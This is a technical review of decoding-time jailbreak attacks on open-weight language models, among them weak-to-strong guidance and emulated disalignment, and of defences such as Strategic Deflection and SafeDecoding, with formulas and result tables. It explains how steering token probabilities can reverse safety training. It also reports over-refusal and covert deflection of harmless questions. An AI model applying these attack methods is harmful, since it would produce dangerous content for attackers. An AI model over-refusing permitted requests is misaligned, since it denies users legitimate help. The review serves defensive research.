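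On gpt-oss-120b, the original attack's success rate stayed below 30%. Lu and colleagues link this model's resistance to newer training methods, including deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. But their modified combination rule raised the success rate to that of the small unsafe model, so gpt-oss-120b is less resistant to guidance in general than the original attack's low success rate suggested. On Llama-3.3-70B, which had no comparable protection, they describe the modified rule as strong and "generally competitive" with the older ones.

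### The gradient-ascent defence

Zhao and colleagues also tried gradient ascent as a defence. Gradient ascent adjusts a model's parameters to make example answers less probable, the reverse of normal training. The team applied 100 such updates to Llama-2-13B-Chat, using 200 harmful questions and answers. The model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems barely changed, falling from 32.2% to 31.5% with one worked example in the prompt and from 35.0% to 34.9% with three.

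According to the paper's introduction, the defence reduced attack success by 20%. The results section gives a drop of only 5 to 10 percentage points for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Since that attack had succeeded around 99% of the time without the defence, it would still have worked on about nine requests in ten. The drop was larger, between 20 and 40 points, for the attack that varies the sampling settings.

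The arithmetic suggests this is because the defence changes the large model but not the small pair, which steers as strongly as before. In the example at the start of this section, the defence would have to lower the large model's probability of "Sure" from 5% to about 0.5% before "Sorry" again became the more likely first word under steering. A larger guidance weight would require an even bigger reduction.

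### Who controls decoding

The attacker has to change the token probabilities before the software picks a token. In a hosted service, the company running the model picks each token, and customers can use only the probabilities its interface returns. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks on closed models as theoretically feasible but unverified. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) expect attacks of this type to weaken when an interface hides the model's probabilities.

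Anyone who downloads open weights controls how the model is run. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that a closed service can add filters around its model, while someone running a model locally can switch such filters off. The same applies to guidance as a safety tool. A company that steers its chatbot with a small safe model protects the chatbot's users, even if the large model is open-weight, but this does not stop anyone from downloading the same large model and running it without the guide.

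A developer releasing open weights therefore has to put any lasting protection into the parameters. An attacker can still retrain the model, but that takes more work than leaving out a separate safety program, especially for a very large model.

### Strategic Deflection

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, but an attacker who controls decoding can make refusals unlikely. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to give a harmless answer on a related subject. For example, a model pushed to help with a museum theft would explain how museums protect their collections.

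They began with the 100 instructions in MaliciousInstruct and used GPT-4o to rewrite each as a harmless question on the same subject. They also collected 34 typical compliant openings. For each combination of instruction and opening, Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote one answer to the harmless question and one to the original request. Both began with the same opening. This gave 3,400 pairs, of which 2,890 went into training. The training method, called contrastive preference optimisation, minimises

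$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+|p) - \beta \log \pi(y^-|p)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y^+|p)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here *p* is the harmful request, *y*⁺ the harmless answer and *y*⁻ the harmful one, and π is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and λ set the strength of the two parts. Because both answers start with the same words, the probability of the opening cancels out of the first part. That part can only teach the model what to write after it has apparently agreed to help. The second part raises the probability of the entire harmless answer, including its compliant opening.

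Rachidy and colleagues tested the result on AdvBench with an attack that forces a compliant opening and suppresses words associated with refusing. Gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model, judged whether each response was harmful. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Attack, original model | Attack, after deflection training | Plain request, original model | Plain request, after deflection training |
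|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.6 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7 | 13.1 | 36.2 | 0.4 |

On Llama-2 they also tried the "deep alignment" method of Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The attack still succeeded 59.4% of the time, probably because suppressing refusal words, which deflection doesn't need, blocks a late refusal as well as an early one.

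The training had little effect on general ability. On four 100-question tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics, most scores changed by two points or less, and the largest change was a six-point gain in truthfulness for Mistral. But these tests don't measure whether a model also deflects harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Such deflections could be harder to notice than refusals, because the user would get a fluent answer to a different question.

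Llama-3.2's rate of open refusals to plain harmful requests also fell from 95.8% to 85.6%, possibly because the second part of the training formula rewards compliant openings. The judge found no harmful answers among the responses to these requests, so the model was apparently deflecting some requests it used to refuse.

The training method mattered a great deal. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, a more common method, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 8.5%. This may be because direct preference optimisation has no separate term that raises the probability of the harmless answer. The good results are specific to one training method, not to deflection in general, and they come from models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones weak-to-strong jailbreaking is meant for.

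Rachidy and colleagues did not test deflection against small-model guidance. Deflection may help, because guidance is strongest at the start of an answer and deflection acts later. Once the two small models make similar predictions, the large model's own tendency towards harmless content should determine how the answer continues. However, the unsafe guide makes particular harmful content more likely, as well as compliant openings. If its predictions still differ from the aligned guide's at the few words where harmful and harmless answers diverge, guidance could steer the large model into a harmful answer despite deflection.

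### Other training-based defences

Several other methods try to extend the effect of safety training beyond the opening of an answer. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares some of them, including DeepRefusal, which repeatedly disables a model's internal signal for refusing during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that extending refusals further into an answer is not enough, because harmful text inserted partway through can redirect a model even after it has begun by refusing. It proposes training models to recover from harmful text at any point in the answer.

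Protecting a model against one kind of tampering may leave it vulnerable to others. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied two safeguards meant to stop people from retraining open-weight models for harmful purposes. They used attacks that need no retraining, including prefilling. Attack success, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They conclude that the safeguards preserve refusals but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking draws on that knowledge too, though Kuo and colleagues did not test it. Adding one of their attacks to the training process lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%.

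## Emulated disalignment: reversing safety training without any training

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking worked best with a small model that someone had deliberately made unsafe. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, dropped that requirement. Their attack needs only a base model and its aligned version, both exactly as published, and pushes the base model's predictions away from the aligned model's:

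$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(\text{token}) \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{base}}(\text{token})}{p_{\text{align}}(\text{token})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Emulated disalignment applies the DExperts rule with the base model as both the steered model and the expert, and the aligned model as the anti-expert. The two models can be the same size, as they are in the main experiments. The attack therefore tests whether the log-ratio between a base model and its aligned version captures safety training well enough to reverse it, rather than whether small models can guide large ones.

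### The log-ratio as a reward

The argument builds on emulated fine-tuning. Preference training tries to produce answers that score well on some reward *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* a whole answer, without moving too far from the base model. Formally, it looks for the distribution π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

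where β sets the price of moving away. The solution is

$$\pi_{\text{align}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, put the solution back into the objective, which then equals β ln *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π_align). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π_align.

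Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log-ratio ranks those answers in the same order as the reward does. Anyone with both models can compute the log-ratio without seeing the developer's reward model. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 100 and the aligned model gives it 1 in 10,000, the log-ratio is −4.6, which means training penalised that answer heavily.

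Zhou and colleagues then ask what would happen if someone trained the base model to minimise this reward. They call such training disalignment. The solution has the same form with the sign of the reward reversed, and substituting the log-ratio for the reward gives

$$\pi_{\text{reversed}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{align}}(y|x)^{\alpha}}$$

so the outcome of the training can be written down without doing any.

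The formula also explains the paper's claim that stronger alignment gives an attacker more to reverse. *BSO* (2026), a safety-training method that starts from the same solution, subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe answer. As the penalty grows, the ideal aligned model's probability of an unsafe answer shrinks towards zero, and reversing the reward would then put nearly all the probability on unsafe answers.

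"Reward" is a loose term here. Mitchell and colleagues note that the derivation fits any fine-tuned model, whatever the training method, because the log-ratio can always serve as the definition of the reward. The recovered reward so defined covers everything fine-tuning changed, including tone and format. Zhou and colleagues tested this reward on pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same harmful requests. The safe answers scored higher in every model family, though the plots show only the lowest 15% of scores.

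A log-ratio may also capture the wording of safe answers better than their meaning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models, which score an answer from the network's internal representation of it. They trained both from the same language models on the same data. The log-ratio rewards were usually worse at ranking paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Reversing a log-ratio might therefore push a model away from familiar refusal phrases more than from safe content in general.

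### Whole answers and single tokens

The formula is exact for whole answers, but using it directly would require adding up the scores of every possible answer. Zhou and colleagues instead apply it one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

Suppose an answer has only two steps, an opening ("Sure" or "Well") and a continuation that is either harmful or harmless. The base and aligned models choose each opening half the time. After "Sure", the base model continues harmfully 50% of the time and the aligned model 10%. After "Well", both do so 10% of the time. With α = 1, the probabilities are:

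| Answer | Base | Aligned | Exact reversal | Token-by-token reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", harmful | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| "Sure", harmless | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| "Well", harmful | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| "Well", harmless | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The exact reversal gives a harmful answer 69% of the time, and the token-by-token version does so 50% of the time. The token-by-token rule doesn't change the probabilities for the opening, because the two models agree about it. The exact version starts with "Sure" 74% of the time, because that opening leads to the answers that training suppressed most.

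Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the general relation. For a single token,

$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{token})} = r(\text{token}) + V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before})$$

where *V* measures how much reward the model can still expect from a given point on. Over a whole answer the *V* terms cancel, leaving the total reward minus a constant. At a single token they don't. Reversing the goal also changes what the model can expect later, and the new *V* is not just the old one with a minus sign. In the example, both openings have the same *V* under the original goal, but "Sure" has a higher one under the reversed goal. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) writes out the exact calculation for each token, which works backwards from every possible ending. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with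 Sampling*, prove that a similar gap arises in a simpler case, when software raises a single model's probabilities to a power.

The approximation can still work well. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same mixture of a reference model and its aligned version to adjust how strongly alignment affects the output. A setting of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the aligned model, and higher values exaggerate the alignment. Emulated disalignment corresponds to a setting below 0. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by Google's PaLM 2, the token-by-token mixture performed much like models retrained at the matching strength, even at settings somewhat above 1. At extreme settings the text lost coherence. These tests support the approximation for positive settings, but not necessarily for negative ones.

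Other work uses the contrast to strengthen safety training. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) picks the token with the highest log-ratio among those the aligned model finds plausible. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) penalises tokens that the base model favours. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of a prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by two points or less.

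### Results on four model families

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Three pairs included an ordinary base model: Llama-1 with Vicuna, Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. The fourth paired Alpaca, which follows instructions but has no safety training, with its safety-trained version, Beaver. The researchers drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless queries from each of three datasets. Two automatic classifiers flagged harmful responses: OpenAI's moderation tool, which took only the response as input, and Meta's Llama Guard, which also took the query.

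The paper measures the harmful rate, the share of all responses that a judge flagged. This differs from an attack success rate because half the queries were harmless and because a hostile remark counts even if it doesn't help anyone do something dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the question was an innocent one about a public holiday, and both judges flagged the answer as hateful.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave the base model and the aligned model an instruction to behave maliciously. A third comparison method contrasted the base model with itself, once with a malicious instruction and once with a benign one. These are the average harmful rates, in per cent:

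| Family | Prompted base | Prompted aligned | Base against itself | Emulated disalignment | Ratio to prompted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 9.0 | 47.5 | 57.6 | 2.1 |

Emulated disalignment had the highest harmful rate in 43 of 48 comparisons, counting each model family, dataset, query type and judge separately. These included all 24 comparisons judged by Llama Guard. The five exceptions all involved harmful queries judged by OpenAI's tool.

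The attack doubles the harmfulness of the base model only for Alpaca, although the paper's abstract says it does so for base models in general. Across the four families, the average harmful rate rose from 20.9% to 38.4%, a factor of 1.8. Most of the relative increase came from harmless queries. For Llama-2, the harmful rate rose from 10.6% to 28.3% on harmless queries and from 32.1% to 45.8% on harmful ones. In every family, the rate on harmful queries rose by between a third and a half.

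Zhou and colleagues expected the method to work mainly on harmful queries, since reversing the reward on a harmless one should just make the answer less helpful. Their explanation for the harmful answers to harmless queries is that the malicious instruction sometimes makes the base model begin with something harmful. The models then continue that harmful text, and the contrast between them makes it worse.

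Some of the increase doesn't depend on safety training. Contrasting Alpaca with itself produced two thirds of the gain over the prompted base model, and for Llama-2 the share was 43%. For Mistral it was only 14%, so nearly all of the gain came from the aligned model. In a separate test on the other three families, Zhou and colleagues gave the benign copy of the base model five examples of safe answers, but it was still a far less effective anti-expert than a real aligned model. The aligned model's log-ratio evidently contains information that a prompt can't easily reproduce.

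As the guidance weight increased, the harmful rate first rose and then fell for each of the Llama-2 models, which had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It fell because the text became repetitive and finally meaningless. Reward-based training has a similar failure, in which optimizing a model too strongly for its reward makes its answers worse.

### When safer models become more harmful

To test whether safer models are more dangerous once reversed, Zhou and colleagues trained seven models from one base model, using direct preference optimisation on human preferences between safer and less safe responses. The strength of alignment ranged from very weak to very strong. They trained a second series on the reversed preferences to see what direct disalignment would produce. A separate reward model, trained on the same preference data, scored the safety of every model's responses to harmful queries.

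Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model, the more harmful its reversed version. Emulated disalignment even produced more harmful responses than direct training did. This is odd because, at α = 1, the exact formula predicts that reversing an aligned model gives the same distribution as training on the opposite reward at the same strength. Either the direct training fell short of its optimum, or the token-by-token approximation happened to favour harmful answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that reversal is better than training in general.

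At the strongest setting, however, emulated disalignment did far worse than direct training, and a larger guidance weight widened the gap. The reversed models tended to give very short answers, which left little room for harm. Zhou and colleagues suspect that sufficiently harmful answers need to be planned as a whole, which a token-by-token method can't do. Dividing by tiny probabilities may also contribute, because a very strongly trained model gives many tokens almost no probability, including harmless ones, and the formula promotes all of them.

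The claim that safety training backfires therefore holds over a range and then fails, at least for this method. The evidence for it also comes from only one kind of training and one learned measure of safety. A commercial model goes through several rounds of training on different data, and we can't tell from this experiment where it would fall on the range.

### A retest on newer models

Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, included the method as a baseline for a new attack. They changed the set-up, using a small base model and its aligned version to steer a larger aligned model. They counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and a GPT judge rated severity from 1 to 5. The results on HarmBench were:

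| Target | Attack success (%) | GPT rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5 | 2.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.0 | 2.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.5 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25.0 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5 | 1.36 |

The attack still suppressed most refusals on Llama, but it was much weaker on Qwen and Gemma 2. Even the high figures overstate the harm, because the "successful" responses from Llama-3.1-70B had an average rating of only about 2.3, assuming every refusal was rated 1. The text was also often poor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the successful responses were more than ten times as hard for a separate language model to predict as those from Qian and colleagues' own attack, which suggests they were incoherent.

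Weak-to-strong jailbreaking showed a similar pattern in the same tests, with 88.5% success on Llama-3.1-70B and 8.5% on Gemma-2-27B. Success depends on the model family, but these tests can't show whether the newer small pairs give a weaker signal or the larger models resist it better. They also don't establish how harmful a reversed Qwen or Gemma base model would be, which was the original question.

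### Releasing base and aligned models together

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the community should reconsider open access to language models, even safety-aligned ones. They direct this at Meta's view that releasing models openly, when done safely, benefits society. They worry that publishing a base model alongside its aligned version gives an attacker both models the attack needs.

But the base model alone is already unsafe. Llama-2's harmful rate was 21.3% with only a malicious instruction, and adding the aligned model raised it to 37.0%. A well-prompted base model is the more relevant comparison. When Zhou and colleagues put five examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the base models alone matched the basic version of the attack. The same examples made emulated disalignment more harmful too, so the aligned model still contributed, but an attacker could get much of the effect without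 it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about base models of the same period. These models rarely refused, and were hard to misuse mainly because they followed instructions badly. Examples in the prompt largely fixed that. GPT-4 rated the responses to 240 harmful questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and detail. The Llama-2-7B base model averaged 4.30, against 3.93 for a chat model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be harmful. The average is a rough measure of danger, since an irrelevant answer can still score well for clarity, but the base model also scored higher on relevance, 4.44 to 3.92.

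Withholding the aligned version would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved and deprive ordinary users of the safer model. Withholding the base version makes more sense, because people can misuse that model without any attack. It wouldn't reliably prevent emulated disalignment, though, because an attacker may be able to substitute another base model with the same vocabulary. Llama-1 and Llama-2 share a vocabulary, and when Zhou and colleagues combined the Llama-1 base model with Llama-2-Chat, the harmful rate was 33.5%, slightly higher than with Llama-1's own aligned version. An attacker could also use prefilling or retraining, which need only the aligned model.

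## SafeDecoding: raising the probability of a refusal in the first two tokens

An aligned model still assigns some probability to refusing when a jailbreak succeeds. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, in *SafeDecoding*. They tested it under GCG, an attack that appends a computer-optimised string of characters to a harmful request. "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the most probable. The SafeDecoding defence raises the probability of such tokens at the start of an answer.

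### The expert and the candidate tokens

The method needs an expert that refuses more reliably than the target model. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, had the target answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. They then used LoRA to train a copy of the target on these refusals, at most 72 in total, in less than a minute. They used the target's own refusals because training on answers from other sources can shift the distribution of the first few tokens. The two models might then agree only on tokens that make no sense in context.

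SafeDecoding's main expert is a tuned copy of the target, so it is the same size as the target. The method uses arithmetic similar to proxy-tuning's, but it doesn't show that a small model can protect a large one. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues came closer to the DExperts design by steering the target with a pair of small models, one of them safety-tuned. They report attack success rates near zero.

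SafeDecoding uses the tuned copy (the expert) for only the first two tokens and has the original model write the rest, because the expert often refuses harmless requests. These refusals are why Vicuna's expert scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, which rates answers to varied instructions out of 10, while the original model scored 6.70.

At each of those two steps, the software takes the most probable tokens from both models, lengthening the two lists equally until they share at least five tokens. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates. Each one gets the score

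$$s(\text{token}) = p(\text{token}) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(\text{token}) - p(\text{token})\big)$$

where *p* is the target's probability and α is 3.

The result depends heavily on how the expert was trained. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried two other experts on Vicuna. GCG succeeded 92% of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter expert, 46% with a full-size copy, and 0% with the original kind of expert. Both replacements were trained on data that teaches a model to recover after a harmful opening, which may explain why they helped less at the first two tokens. Because their training differed from the original expert's, the test can't isolate the effect of size.

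### Mixing probabilities and multiplying ratios

DExperts multiplies the large model's probability by a ratio, while SafeDecoding adds a difference between probabilities. The two rules are easiest to compare when the target is both the steered model and the anti-expert, which makes the DExperts score *p* × (*p*_expert / *p*)^α. At α = 0 both rules return the target's distribution, and at α = 1 both return the expert's. Above 1, both extrapolate beyond the expert's distribution, but in different ways.

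Suppose a jailbreak has made "Sure" the target's favourite first word, and only four words are possible. With α = 3:

| Token | Target | Expert | SafeDecoding score | Negatives set to zero, then rescaled | Softmax of the scores | Log-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.000005 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
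| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

The score for "Sure" is 0.80 + 3 × (0.05 − 0.80) = −1.45, which can't be a probability. Xu and colleagues say only that they normalise the scores to add up to 1. These four scores already add up to 1, so dividing by their total would leave the negative value in place. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) suggest a softmax, which makes every value positive. Setting negative scores to zero would also work.

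The choice makes no difference with greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main experiments, because "I" has the highest score either way. It matters with sampling, because the softmax leaves "Sure" a 2% chance and doubles the probability of "The", even though both models gave that word the same probability. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded somewhat more often with sampling, which they attribute to the software still drawing some harmful tokens whose probability the method had reduced.

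Negative scores are fairly common. At α = 3, a token's score is negative whenever the expert assigns it less than two thirds of the probability that the target does, which can happen even with harmless words. Shen and colleagues' own method avoids negative scores by keeping α between 0 and 1, which makes the score a weighted average of the two probabilities.

Mixing has an advantage with rare tokens. Suppose α = 3, and the target gives a token a probability of 0.0001 while the expert gives it 0.01. The token's mixed score is only about 0.03, but its log-ratio score is 0.0001 × 100³ = 100, almost three times the score of "I" before rescaling. A mixed score at this α can never exceed three times the expert's probability, whereas a log-ratio score has no such limit, which is why DExperts discards unlikely tokens first.

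SafeDecoding can also fail because of its candidate list. If the target model ranks the expert model's most probable refusal word too low, that word never becomes a candidate, however high a probability the expert gives it. The defence therefore works only if refusal words stay near the top of the target's ranking.

### Results against six jailbreaks

Xu and colleagues tested six attacks on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The success rates, in per cent, were:

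| Attack | How it changes the request | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Appends an optimised string | 100 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 88 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PAIR | Has another language model revise the prompt | 88 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| DeepInception | Nests the request in layers of fiction | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
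| SAP30 | Uses semi-automatically written prompts | 83 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Template | Uses jailbreak templates collected online | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first three attacks used 50 harmful requests each, so 4% means two successes. GPT-4 also rated Vicuna's responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the attacks ranged from 3.6 to 4.9 without SafeDecoding and from 1.1 to 1.4 with it, so the improvement on Vicuna doesn't depend on the phrase list. Llama-2 had little room to improve.

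Vicuna's expert alone did slightly worse than the combination. For example, PAIR succeeded against the expert 18% of the time, compared with 4% against SafeDecoding. This fits the arithmetic, since α = 3 pushes the opening further towards refusal than the expert alone does.

The defence was much weaker on Dolphin, a version of Llama-2 without safety training. Plain harmful requests from AdvBench still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 90%, and DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defence. The method therefore seems to need a target model that already tends to refuse, although the paper describes it as effective on Dolphin too.

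Helpfulness on general instructions fell only slightly. The MT-Bench score dropped from 6.70 to 6.63 (1%) on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 (5%) on Llama-2. Generation took only 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2, because the expert runs for just the first two tokens.

An attacker who knew about the defence could search for prompts that get past it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose choosing α and the number of steered tokens at random, so that attackers can't plan for fixed values.

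### Judging by refusal keywords

Searching responses for refusal phrases such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an" is an especially unreliable way to judge SafeDecoding, because the method raises the probability of those words. A response that contains one of the phrases anywhere counts as a refusal, even if it goes on to answer the request in full. A harmless, off-topic reply that contains none of them can also count as a successful attack.

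The first error was large for Guanaco, another open model. With SafeDecoding in place, DeepInception succeeded only 2% of the time according to the phrase list, but GPT-4 gave the responses an average harm rating of 2.54. If 98% of the responses had been real refusals rated 1, the average could not have been higher than 1.08. At least 38% must have been rated above 1.

On Llama-2, SafeDecoding cut PAIR's success rate from 18% to 4%, but the harm rating fell only from 1.18 to 1.14. Most of the replies originally counted as successes were apparently harmless.

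XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, gives a more direct comparison. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used it to measure over-refusal in Llama-2-7B in two ways. Without a defence, a language model classified 20.0% of the answers as refusals, and phrase matching classified 26.8%. With SafeDecoding, the figures rose to 28.4% and 65.6%. Over-refusal increased, but at least 37% of the answers with SafeDecoding contained a refusal phrase and were not classified as refusals by the language model. Many of these may have opened with an apology and then answered the question.

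### Refusing and then complying

The same thing can happen with harmful requests. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses (12%), the model first rejected the request and then went along with it, though they call such cases rare. In their published example, Guanaco's response begins with "I am sorry" and states that it can't write a story with so many characters, but then gives a general overview anyway. A check against the phrase list would count this response as a refusal.

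The first two tokens can be as little as "I am", and the original model chooses every token after them. Those words make a refusal likely but don't guarantee one. The jailbreak prompt still influences every later token, so a model vulnerable to it can sometimes abandon a refusal even thirty words in. Prefilling makes this weakness worse, because the attacker fixes the opening before SafeDecoding can act.

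Xu and colleagues limited SafeDecoding to the opening tokens because they expected steering every token to slow generation and make answers too cautious. On Vicuna, they found that steering beyond the second token did little to further reduce attack success or harm ratings.

### Retests on newer models

Shen and colleagues retested SafeDecoding with Qwen-max, an Alibaba model, as the judge. They also tested their own method, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding, which can act at any point in an answer. It uses a small expert from the same model family and measures how much the expert and the target disagree at each step:

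$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \big|p(v) - p_{\text{expert}}(v)\big|$$

In the four-word example above, this comes to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software adds each new value to a running total that fades over time. When the total passes a threshold, the software mixes the two distributions for that token and resets the total. Before generation, it also uses the target to rate the prompt's risk. The guidance weight is 0.9 for prompts rated risky and 0.1 for the rest, which limits the damage when a small expert's predictions differ only because it is less capable.

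These are the attack success rates and the GSM8K mathematics scores, in per cent:

| Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 96 | 76 | 86 | 21.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | SafeDecoding | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | Neuron-guided | 4 | 6 | 2 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0 | 10 | 8 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeDecoding | 0 | 8 | 2 | 68.7 |
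| Llama-3.1-8B | Neuron-guided | 2 | 2 | 0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0 | 26 | 6 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeDecoding | 2 | 16 | 14 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neuron-guided | 0 | 8 | 0 | 93.3 |

SafeDecoding's original result on Vicuna still holds with a better judge. On the two newer models, these attacks rarely worked even without the defence, and SafeDecoding made AutoDAN slightly more successful against Qwen3. SafeDecoding also harmed performance in mathematics far more than the small MT-Bench losses suggested, halving Vicuna's accuracy. Changing the first two tokens may have led the model to skip the intermediate steps, though Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

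The neuron-guided method kept more of the mathematical ability, but it raised the error rate on XSTest, which here covered both safe and unsafe questions, from 14.0% to 18.2% on Vicuna and from 15.6% to 21.8% on Llama-3.1. It also relies on the target model's own risk rating, which might be wrong when a request is well disguised.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeDecoding against seven jailbreaks, several of them newer, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. SafeDecoding reduced the average attack success rate from 69.0% to 67.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.7% to 80.7% on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 81% to 87% on Qwen2.5 but fell from 49% to 42% on Mistral.

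### Looking for safety signals throughout the answer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after producing harmful text. They took this as a sign that the model can still recognise the harm but doesn't stop because it tends to continue the text fluently. Their method, SafeProbing, tests for this recognition while the model is writing.

At a random 20% of steps, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer and appends the words "Note that this is". It then measures how readily a model would continue with "illegal and unethical", using the average loss over the *n* tokens of that phrase:

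$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(d_i \mid \text{prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is"}, d_{<i})$$

A low loss means the model assigns the phrase a high probability as a continuation. If the loss drops below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.14, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and generation continues unchanged. SafeProbing reads token probabilities without reweighting them.

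One published example disguises a harmful request as a table to complete. The loss was 8.63 after the opening sentence, fell to 0.37 in the middle of the harmful instructions, and rose to 6.49 by the end. The opening looked like the start of any helpful answer, so a defence that acts only on the first two tokens would have had little evidence of harm to act on. A check on the finished answer would also have missed the harm.

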